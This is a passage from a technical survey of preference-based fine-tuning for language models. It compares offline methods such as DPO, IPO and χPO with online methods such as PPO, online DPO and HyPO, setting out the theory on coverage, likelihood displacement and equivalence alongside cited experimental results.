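To measure its effect, they compared offline methods with each other. In the ten-token task, IPO beat supervised training on the best of ten responses. Supervised training nearly matched IPO when they added a loss term that lowered the probability of the other nine. In Min Length and Skew Length, DPO produced much shorter responses than supervised training on the preferred ones, while in Mode Length the methods performed alike. DPO also improved more than supervised training on AlpacaFarm, and on UltraFeedback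 with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

The benefit of a negative gradient adds to that of fresh sampling. Online DPO, which has both, learned faster than offline DPO, PPO and the online supervised methods in Min Length and Skew Length. Comparing PPO with plain supervised training therefore overstates the contribution of sampling, because PPO also benefits from its negative gradient. Offline DPO is the fairer baseline, and PPO's advantage over it is smaller.

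### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

Tajwar and colleagues explain both effects with a distinction between two ways of measuring how far a policy $\pi$ is from the optimal policy $\pi^*$. The KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the order matters:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) \quad\text{(forward)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) \quad\text{(reverse)}.$$

The forward divergence averages over responses that the optimal policy would write. It becomes large if $\pi$ gives any of them too little probability, so minimising it is *mode-covering*: it spreads probability over all the good responses. The reverse divergence averages over responses that $\pi$ writes. It becomes large if $\pi$ writes something that the optimal policy would be unlikely to write, but it can stay small if $\pi$ omits some good responses. Minimising it is therefore *mode-seeking*, because a policy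 can lower it by concentrating on a few good responses.

Online reinforcement learning is mode-seeking, because its KL-penalised objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence. Supervised training on a fixed set of weighted responses minimises a forward KL divergence. Tajwar and colleagues prove a weaker result for losses like DPO's, which also push down the probability of rejected responses. For any preferred response, there is some rejected response for which training with this push widens the gap between the two at least as much as training without it.

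Textbooks usually bring up the distinction when a model is too simple to match its target. Here the policy can match it exactly, and the two objectives differ only in the route they take. If each response has its own logit, $p$ is the current policy and $q$ the target, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of response $y$ by

$$\eta\,\big(q(y) - p(y)\big) \quad\text{(forward)}, \qquad \eta\, p(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right] \quad\text{(reverse)}.$$

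Applied to the four-response example, with the optimum at β = 0.5 as the target, the formulas give these changes for $\eta = 1$:

| Response | Current probability | Target probability | Forward step | Reverse step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.49 | −0.72 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.24 | +0.05 | +0.49 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.69 | +0.68 | +0.07 |

The reverse step takes probability from A faster and gives most of it to C, a good response the policy already writes fairly often. This is the rapid reorganisation Tajwar and colleagues have in mind. The push on D is only about a tenth of that in the forward step because, as with the policy gradient, D's low probability keeps it small. In one case of their theorem, where two responses should have equal probability and both have too little, the reverse divergence can likewise favour the one that is already more common.

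So mode-seeking explains why training moves quickly towards the better responses that the policy already samples. It doesn't explain how training finds a peak that the policy almost never samples, and early in training it makes finding that peak harder. The forward step looks better in the table only because it assumes that the training data come from the target distribution, in which D is common. If a supervised run used a fixed sample without D, nothing in the sample would push D's probability up.

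Offline and online DPO are both mode-seeking under this account, so it also can't explain by itself why one beats the other. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, with fresh sampling supplying new responses and the negative gradient making better use of them.

### Offline training on the data from an online run

If offline training does worse because its data lack the responses that online training finds, adding those responses to the data should close the gap. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

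The experiments used four public preference datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model relabelled every pair and stood in for human judgement throughout. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the relabelled pairs. The online runs first trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to label fresh samples from the policy. Both used the IPO loss, so the main difference was the source of the training pairs.

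A policy that drifts further from its starting point can gain more from training, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the supervised model. At the same divergence, the online policies generally beat a fixed opponent more often than the offline policies did. Their best result was also higher on all four datasets, with the clearest gains on summarisation and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline runs but used one setting for all the online runs, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap.

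They then saved every pair from an online run, along with the preference model's label. A run of 4,000 steps with 32 pairs each gives 128,000 pairs. When they trained offline on the pairs in their original order, the results matched the online run almost exactly, as expected, because the starting point and updates were the same. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the online run's advantage disappeared. On three of the four datasets, the shuffled data were little better than the original offline data, although they contained every response that the successful run had trained on.

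This is evidence that missing responses are not the whole explanation. The shuffled data include whatever high-scoring responses the online policy found, and the labels reflect the preference model's judgements of them. But an offline learner still needs to train on them at the right time. Early in a shuffled run, the policy may train on two responses from a much later policy, neither of which it would write itself. It can learn to rank them without becoming likely to write either one. The order doesn't have to be exact, since performance held steady under a small amount of shuffling and fell only when the pairs were well mixed.

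Several results suggest that missing data may still explain part of the gap between online and offline training. On the chat dataset, offline training on the shuffled pairs came close to online training. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the winner of each pair, the shuffled data matched the online results more generally. Larger policies also depended less on the order of the data. As the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed on two of the three datasets tested, while the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly. Coverage could therefore matter more for large models than the main experiment suggests.

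Tang and colleagues sampled both responses in every pair from the final online policy and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the supervised model, even though the policy that wrote them was far better. Pairing responses from an early online policy with responses from a late one didn't help much either. In the more useful datasets, at least one response in each pair came from the supervised model, where training begins. Data near a reward peak seem to be of limited use unless something connects them to what the policy currently writes.

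The experiment tests whether coverage explains the online advantage, but only indirectly tests whether a distant peak does. It doesn't locate the peak, and Tang and colleagues say they did not investigate whether the gap disappears when the reward peaks within the offline data. Their preference model also reads two responses together and predicts the winner, so it needn't give each response a single score, and there may be no well-defined peak.

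### Ranking well and writing well

A policy trained with DPO or IPO is also an implicit reward model, so it can both write and rank responses. Tang and colleagues found no relationship between how well a policy ranks responses and how well it writes them.

The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. The online policies scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, yet they wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little correlation with response quality. Neither the offline nor the online policies could reliably rank their own samples. An optimal policy could, so all of them were probably far from the optimum that the theory describes.

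The separate preference model was the best classifier, with 70% to 90% accuracy on its training data. On pairs from the online run it also beat both kinds of policy, though its accuracy fell as the run moved away from the original data. Part of this lead may come from reading both responses at once, which a policy used as a classifier can't do. Tang and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would compare the policies with a reward model that scores one response at a time.

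They attribute the contrast to the data each method trains on. An offline policy trains on the same pairs throughout and gradually learns to separate them. An online policy's pairs change whenever the policy does, so it never fully learns to separate a fixed set, but each update acts on responses it is currently likely to generate. This helps explain the order effect. It also means that a better score on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that a policy will generate better text.

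### How often the samples must be refreshed

PPO differs from DPO both in its loss and in training on fresh samples, so any difference in their results could come from either or both. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares the two across a wide variety of datasets and evaluations, and also varies the reward model and the prompts used in PPO. Such a comparison helps a developer choose between the complete methods, but it doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the fresh samples.

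In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss and varied how often the policy generated new responses. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. In the offline runs, the model generated all its responses before training began. In the online runs it generated new ones at every step, and in the "semi-online" runs every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

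For chat, the public reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. For mathematics, a program checked answers against a reference solution, and each pair combined a correct response with an incorrect one.

| Responses refreshed | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (judge: GPT-4) | Arena-Hard (judge: GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
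| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every step (online) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

Most of the benefit came from refreshing the responses at all. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step. On chat, refreshing every 5 or 10 steps recovered most of the online gain, but refreshing every 100 steps made training unstable. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling is harmless, and with the success of repeated passes in Tajwar and colleagues' PPO runs. The policy can learn from slightly outdated samples as long as they are refreshed as it changes.

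Lanchantin and colleagues used the reward model to label the offline pairs too, so "offline" here doesn't mean training on a fixed set of human comparisons. Since both kinds of run used the same reward model, the large gap on chat can't come from the reward model capturing something in the human data that DPO missed. It comes from applying the reward model to new responses as the policy changes. That fits the idea of sampling towards a distant peak, but it would also fit the order effect in Tang and colleagues' experiment, and nobody measured where Athene's scores were highest.

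The mathematics results show that online training can beat offline training by about five points without a learned reward. But the checker gives the online run correct information about every new answer, as the known reward did in the ten-token task. Only the chat runs rely on a frozen model of human preferences.

In those chat runs, Lanchantin and colleagues didn't compare policies at equal KL divergence. In some DPO runs, they also updated the reference policy along with the model that generated the samples, which lets a policy drift further under the same penalty. Athene also tends to score long answers higher, and responses grew longer during online and semi-online training. They chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward and used evaluations that correct for length, so length alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The improvement was also limited to what the reward model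 measured. After online training on chat, the model's Math500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

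## What offline training leaves undetermined outside its data

The offline loss does not depend on how the policy divides its probability among responses that appear in no preference pair. The network, the starting policy and the optimiser determine that division instead. Offline training can still reach responses outside its data, as the near-empty responses in Tajwar and colleagues' length task showed.

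### What the loss fixes

For each pair, the DPO and IPO losses depend on the policy only through $h$, the difference between the two responses' values of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Comparisons that link $k$ responses therefore constrain $k-1$ ratios between their probabilities but not their total probability, as in the four-response example.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that training moves the policy even on prompts where the reference policy was already ideal, because $h$ is zero wherever the two policies are equal, and moving it away from zero almost always lowers the loss. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions and for a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO, that a minimiser that does better than the reference policy on prompts where the reference is poor must do worse on prompts where the reference is ideal.

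The loss doesn't say where the free probability goes, but a gradient step has to put it somewhere. Suppose each response has its own logit. A DPO step raises the preferred response's logit by some amount $\delta$, lowers the rejected one's by $\delta$ and leaves the others alone. The probabilities must still sum to one, so to first order the log-probability of every unseen response changes by

$$-\delta\,\big(\pi(y_w) - \pi(y_l)\big).$$

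Unseen responses gain probability whenever the rejected response is more probable than the preferred one. Suppose the preferred response has 10%, the rejected one 50%, and all unseen responses together 40%. A step with $\delta = 1$ moves the preferred response to 32%, the rejected one to 21%, and the unseen responses to 47%. With the label reversed, the unseen responses drop to 22%, although nobody judged them in either case. In a real language model, updates to the shared parameters also change the logits of unseen responses, in directions that depend on the network.

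### DPO solutions that favour unseen responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, turn this freedom into a theorem. They show that any policy obtained by fitting a reward model and then optimising it exactly also minimises the DPO loss, because the exact solution converts a best-fitting reward function into a policy with the same loss. The converse fails. In their counterexample, the only comparison has $y_1$ beating $y_2$:

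| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the preferred response $y_1$ probability $a$ and the rejected response $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. This loss is minimized at $b=0$ for any $a>0$, so the policy can give 90% of its probability to $y_3$, a response outside the preference data. PPO cannot produce this policy because the reference policy gives $y_3$ zero probability, which would make the KL penalty infinite.

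The second half of the theorem applies only when the reference policy gives $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero, which a language model's softmax never does. If $y_3$ has any positive probability, some reward function scores it highly enough that exact KL-penalised optimisation returns the same odd policy. The methods then differ only if the fitted reward model gives $y_3$ a more moderate score than DPO's implicit reward does.

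In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also scored some unseen responses too highly, but PPO, with its KL penalty, kept their probability low.

Their larger experiments used Llama 2 7B and SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Separate evaluation models judged the results:

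| Training | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO, after supervised training on the dataset's safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO, after the same supervised training | 4.47 | 99.6% |

The supervised model had learned from a different dataset, so it matched the SafeRLHF responses poorly, and reducing this mismatch improved DPO substantially. Iterative DPO, in which a learned reward model labels the policy's own new responses, performed as well as PPO on safety but not on helpfulness.

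DPO failed most severely on CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems and PPO 22.4%, when each could submit ten programs chosen from a thousand. DPO solved none and wrote many meaningless snippets, as one would expect if training had lowered the probability of both the correct and the incorrect programs in its pairs. But PPO's reward here came from running test cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a frozen reward model. PPO also needed careful tuning. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, a basic version scored 18.0%, well below the supervised model's 38.6%. Normalised advantages, much larger batches and a slowly updated reference policy raised PPO's score to 44.4%.

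### Global and partial coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that earlier counterexamples let the learned reward be arbitrarily wrong and treat preferences as certain, which no bounded reward could produce. They give DPO a better chance. The true reward is bounded, and both the explicit reward model and DPO's implicit one are accurate on the reference policy's responses, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. The reference policy also writes the preference data. They then compare two conditions:

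- *Global coverage* requires $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \le C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy $\pi$, prompt and response.
- *Partial coverage* requires the same inequality, with a constant $C_{\text{KL}}$, only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

Global coverage is a very strong requirement. It must hold for every policy, including those that always write one fixed response, so the reference policy must give each possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 50 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible responses, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least that large.

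Song and colleagues prove that, with global coverage, DPO falls short of the optimum by at most the order of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, but without it there is no guarantee. Their counterexample again has three responses, the third of which the reference policy never produces. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for the first two are both too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Since the implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, each response's probability is $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$ times what it should be. With $\sqrt{\varepsilon}=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, the first two responses lose nearly 10% of their probability, which must go to the third. The KL divergence then becomes infinite and the KL-penalised objective falls to minus infinity, even though the implicit reward is almost exactly right on the responses the reference policy produces. They prove a similar failure for IPO, even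 for a policy that minimises the expected loss exactly.

Partial coverage is enough for online training. The optimised policy must do at least as well as the reference policy on the learned, KL-penalised objective. If learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the policy can gain at most $2R'$ in reward over the reference, so its KL divergence from the reference cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$. Within that distance, its shortfall is at most of order $C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $C_{\text{KL}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$. Measuring the KL divergence requires sampling responses from the policy, which online training does, while offline DPO checks the policy-to-reference probability ratios only on its preference pairs.

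The argument depends heavily on the bound on learned rewards. Song and colleagues concede that an unbounded reward model would break online training too, and defend the assumption by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. The bound on the KL divergence is also loose. With $R'=5$ and $\beta=0.1$ it is 100, and far smaller divergences still allow extreme ratios. For example, a policy at a divergence of about 5 can give 10% of its probability to a response that it makes $e^{50}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. So $C_{\text{KL}}$ may be huge as well. The infinite penalty in the counterexample again arises because the reference policy gives the third response a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were $10^{-100}$, the penalty for the same mistake would still be bad but finite, at about 2.2 units of reward.

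This theory also doesn't fit the reward-peak argument. In this theory, online training wins because it avoids responses that the reference policy hardly ever writes, so it would miss the third response even if that were the best one.

### Coverage that improves during training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the reference policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, study how coverage changes when the current policy generates each new batch. Their policies depend on a fixed set of features, and a labeller supplies correct but noisy Bradley-Terry preferences for new pairs in every round.

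The first batch must contain roughly $C$ comparisons, where $C$ measures how poorly the starting policy covers the features that matter under the target policy. That batch brings the policy closer to the target. Its own responses then cover the target better, so the next batch is more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed to bring the parameters within $\epsilon$ of the target is

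$$\frac{C}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{(offline, worst case)}, \qquad \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\ C\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right)\ \text{(on-policy)},$$

where $R$ limits how far the target's parameters can lie from the starting point. For $C=10{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formulas give a million comparisons offline and about 39,000 on-policy. Both methods still pay the initial cost of $C$, so fresh sampling doesn't remove the difficulty of a very distant target.

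These results may only partly carry over to a frozen reward model, which returns scores instead of noisy labels. Kim and colleagues note that if the labeller is wrong, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences. The same would hold for a reward model's errors. But they also observe that, with fixed features, a learner can recover the target exactly from enough score differences, so repeated sampling is unnecessary. For more general policies, they do prove faster rates for on-policy learning from scores. Well-chosen offline data can also replace some of the on-policy samples. Drawing half the samples from the policy and half from a fixed distribution, designed in advance to vary the features as informatively as possible, removes the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds.

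The algorithm fits each new policy to the latest batch alone, so the theory predicts that pairs from a nearly optimal policy are excellent training data on their own. But Tang and colleagues tried roughly this, training offline on pairs generated by the final online policy, and got little improvement. The theory assumes that each fit finds the exact minimum of a convex loss, but the loss is not convex for large networks.

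### When preferred responses become less likely

When DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely, as Lambert notes it often does, responses outside the pair must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss falls. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

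DPO can make the preferred response less likely even with a single prompt and one-token answers. Researchers asked models whether they agreed with a statement, trained them to give the preferred token and then ran DPO. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 99% to as low as 3% and raised the probability of variants such as "yes", which is harmless. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that became more likely.

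The cause lies in how the network represents tokens. Each token has an output vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the network's hidden state. A DPO step moves the hidden state along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. As an invented two-dimensional example, suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are (−1, 0) for "No", (−1.2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.2, −1). Adding this to the hidden state changes the logits by −0.2 for "No", −1.24 for "Never" and +0.2 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains on both. This is because the first components of the two similar negative answers mostly cancel, and the small remainder happens to point towards "Yes".

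For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden states. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is $\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$. Across subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the preferred responses' probability fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring ones.

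They then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote both responses in its preference pairs, and a judge preferred refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, making them similar to each other, like "No" and "Never". After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B, so collecting the data from the starting policy didn't prevent the problem. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term to the loss did.

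A falling probability is not necessarily a fault, because both responses in a pair may have to lose probability to the best response if it is missing from the data. Song and colleagues demonstrate this with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. The comparisons covered 50 responses and omitted the best one, but the features of those 50 varied enough to determine the reward of all 100. Both DPO and online training made the preferred responses less likely and the unseen best response more likely. DPO therefore extrapolated in a way that, under the reward-peak argument, only online training should manage.

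They then removed the features, so that nothing linked the 500 responses to one another, and compared only half of them. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen half, even though the data contained no information about those responses. Under the update rule above, plain gradient descent from equal starting probabilities would have lowered that average, so something in the set-up other than the loss must have caused the rise.

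### Cautious offline losses

If the trouble is unwarranted movement towards unseen responses, a stronger penalty might prevent it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for the purpose because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. They add a penalty based on the average ratio itself:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

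Up to a constant, the χ² divergence of a policy $\pi$ from the reference policy limits how much larger a reward model's error can be on $\pi$'s responses than on the reference policy's. The offline method χPO makes one main change to DPO. Where the DPO loss has $\log z$, with $z$ the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability, χPO has $z + \log z$. A given difference in reward then produces a much smaller change in probability. If the range of rewards is ten times $\beta$, the KL-penalised optimum can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, while χPO can make it at most about 11 times as likely.

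Huang and colleagues give an example in which the reference policy covers every response. It writes a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have a probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and a fourth response, also worth 0, takes the rest. With $n=100$, the data miss both rare responses about 13% of the time, and the reward model may then guess wrongly which is the good one. For $\beta=0.1$, the exact solutions after a wrong guess are:

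| Policy | Decent response | Bad rare response | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| χPO | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

DPO and χPO fit the same wrong reward here. Exact online training on that reward with a KL penalty would give the same policy as DPO, so the failure comes from the penalty rather than from offline training itself.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with any policy that the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy it could have chosen. The proof assumes that implicit rewards stay within a fixed range for all responses, including those outside the data. χPO's formula alone would not determine the probabilities of responses outside the data, because $k$ responses linked by comparisons still supply only $k-1$ equations.

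Caution is a disadvantage when the reward peak is real. In the four-response example, with learned rewards that follow the feature and β = 0.5, χPO would give D a probability of about 5.5% instead of 69%, regardless of how good D actually is.

A simpler cautious loss adds a supervised term to DPO that keeps typical reference responses probable. That term is XPO's exploration bonus with the sign reversed. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss can fail in the same way as DPO unless the set of possible policies is convex, which is unrealistic for language models. This is a worst-case result, but a supervised term did prevent the drop in refusals in the experiments on likelihood displacement.

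### A KL penalty on the policy's own samples

Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which adds a constraint that their theory says DPO lacks. It trains on the offline pairs with the DPO loss, but also samples responses from the current policy to penalise that policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. These samples are not labelled or scored by a reward model. Sampling in ordinary online training both limits drift and helps find responses with higher rewards, but HyPO uses it only to limit drift. In the four-response example with separate probabilities, a very weak KL penalty would bring D's probability to about 2.5%, close to its original 1%, regardless of D's quality.

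They compared HyPO with DPO on summarisation, using Pythia models and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The policy improved while staying closer to the reference policy. The gains were smaller on general chat with Llama 3 8B Instruct. HyPO scored 30.7 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4 for DPO and 26.0 for the original model. On MT-Bench, another chat test, DPO lowered the original model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO scored 8.09.

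Part of DPO's disadvantage therefore comes from uncontrolled drift, and fresh samples can reduce that drift even if they carry no information about which responses are better. Even with the KL term, HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than the PPO results published for a similar set-up. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage may not fully explain the gains from online training. One hypothesis they offer is that the learned reward function generalises better, but their experiments do not test it.

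## Why the same data and network should give the same result, and do not

A frozen reward model gets all its information about human preferences from the comparisons it was fitted to and the checkpoint it started from, and offline training has access to both. Swamy and colleagues raise this as an objection to any explanation that credits the advantage of online methods to fresh samples.

The *data-processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory, makes the objection precise. Let $H$ stand for what people prefer, $\mathcal{D}$ for the comparisons, $\hat r$ for the reward model and $\pi$ for the policy trained on its scores. With the starting checkpoint held fixed, each of these depends on $H$ only through the one before it, so

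$$I(H;\mathcal{D}) \;\ge\; I(H;\hat r) \;\ge\; I(H;\pi),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Each step can lose information about human preferences, and no step can add any. Sampling adds randomness, but the randomness has nothing to do with what people prefer. Generating text doesn't bring in outside information either. A robot that tries an action may observe a result that nobody could have predicted, but when a language model appends a token, the result is just the old text with one more token.

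Given a reward model, dynamic programming could in principle compute the optimal policy without sampling any responses. The policies in the four-response example came directly from the formula, also without sampling.

However, the inequality limits only information, not the computation needed to use it. The product of two large primes determines both primes, yet finding them can take enormous computation. Sampling might be a computationally efficient way to work out what the comparisons already imply. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that DPO extracts all the information in the comparisons. Part of the score for an unseen response comes from the form of the network, as D's did in the four-response example.

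The objection narrows the reward-peak argument without refuting it. A peak outside the data can help online training only if the reward model extrapolates to it better than the policy does, or if sampling makes it easier to find. The objection also assumes that the reward model and the policy start from the same checkpoint, but a reward model built on a larger or differently trained network can contain information that the policy lacks.

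### Two equivalence theorems

Swamy and colleagues go further and prove that, under idealised conditions, the two methods have exactly the same solutions. Their simpler theorem leaves out the reference policy. In place of the KL penalty, the online stage has a bonus for entropy, $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more widely. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

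- *Matching classes.* The reward model can represent exactly the "local" reward functions that policies in the policy class define through their log-probabilities, and no others.
- *Exact optimisation.* Each stage of training finds the true optimum of its own objective.

The proof then takes three steps.

1. Offline training and reward-model training maximise the same Bradley-Terry likelihood over the same set of functions, so they find the same best-fitting functions.
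2. Because the classes match, a best-fitting reward is also the log-probability of some policy $\hat\pi$, the one that offline training finds: $\hat r(x,y) = \log \hat\pi(y\mid x)$.
3. The online stage maximises $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] + \mathcal{H}(\pi)$. The solution is proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, which is $\hat\pi$ again.

Suppose the best-fitting policy writes A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The corresponding rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Exponentiating them gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so reinforcement learning on this reward produces the policy that offline training already found.

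The theorem for DPO includes the reference policy again, so it needs another assumption. With no limits on the policy, the best DPO solution is the best reference-free solution multiplied by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and rescaled to sum to one. A real network may be able to represent only one of these. Swamy and colleagues therefore assume *realisability*, meaning that the policy class contains every policy that would be optimal for either loss if the network had no limits. The KL-penalised online stage then multiplies $e^{\hat r}$ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which gives the DPO solution.

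Taken literally, realisability is very demanding. If every response appears in just one pair and people judge each pair once, an unlimited policy does best by giving every rejected response a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax can't output. The theorem is better read as a benchmark for what would happen if the network's limits didn't matter.

Neither theorem requires the data to cover any particular response. The theorems don't rule out the reward-peak argument, though, because they equate only sets of solutions, and two training runs can end at different members of the same set. This can happen in the four-response example with separate probabilities, where the comparisons do not determine D's probability.

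There is some evidence that the training method influences which policy is reached. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) reports that, among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on the model's own samples tends to reach those with a small KL divergence from the starting model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end arbitrarily far away. The paper compares reinforcement learning with supervised training, not with DPO, so the finding may not carry over. Even if it does, it gives little support to the reward-peak argument, because a bias towards nearby solutions would not by itself move a policy towards a distant peak.

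### A controlled comparison on Reddit summaries

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the equivalence holds in practice by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. They trained the reward model and the offline policy from the same checkpoint, each for one pass over these comparisons. The online runs used the samples that the reward model ranked best and worst out of 25 per prompt. They ran every method with three random seeds and used GPT-4o to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones on 600 posts.

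Swamy and colleagues later published the paper at the ICLR 2026 conference. The manuscript they submitted for review gives these win rates against the human summaries:

| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
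| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO from the supervised model took as many gradient steps as one pass of offline DPO and scored about six points higher at both sizes. Online DPO from the offline policy is more fairly compared with two passes of offline DPO, which it beat by seven points at 1.4B. So a reward model fitted to comparisons that DPO had already used could still improve the DPO policy.

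With 600 posts, the standard error of a single win rate is about two points. The gaps between online and offline training are probably real, but the 1.4-point difference between the two online runs at 2.8B could easily be noise.

These runs are only loosely "online", because the starting policy generated all the samples in one batch before training and no more were drawn as the policy changed. Each run corresponds to a single round of Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, where refreshing the samples mattered a great deal. The sampling temperature was also only 0.1, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the tenth power. A token that is twice as likely as another at the normal temperature of 1 becomes 1,024 times as likely.

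The 6.4-point gain at 1.4B came from ranking summaries close to what the supervised model would write. Training may have moved the policy beyond those summaries, but no new samples were drawn from the updated policy, so the gradual movement that Tajwar and colleagues describe could not occur within a run. A reward peak at summaries the starting policy rarely writes is therefore unlikely to explain this gain. The peak could still lie outside the preference data at summaries the policy readily writes, because labellers compared summaries from many different models. Swamy and colleagues never measure where the reward model's scores are highest, so their results are only indirect evidence about the reward-peak explanation.

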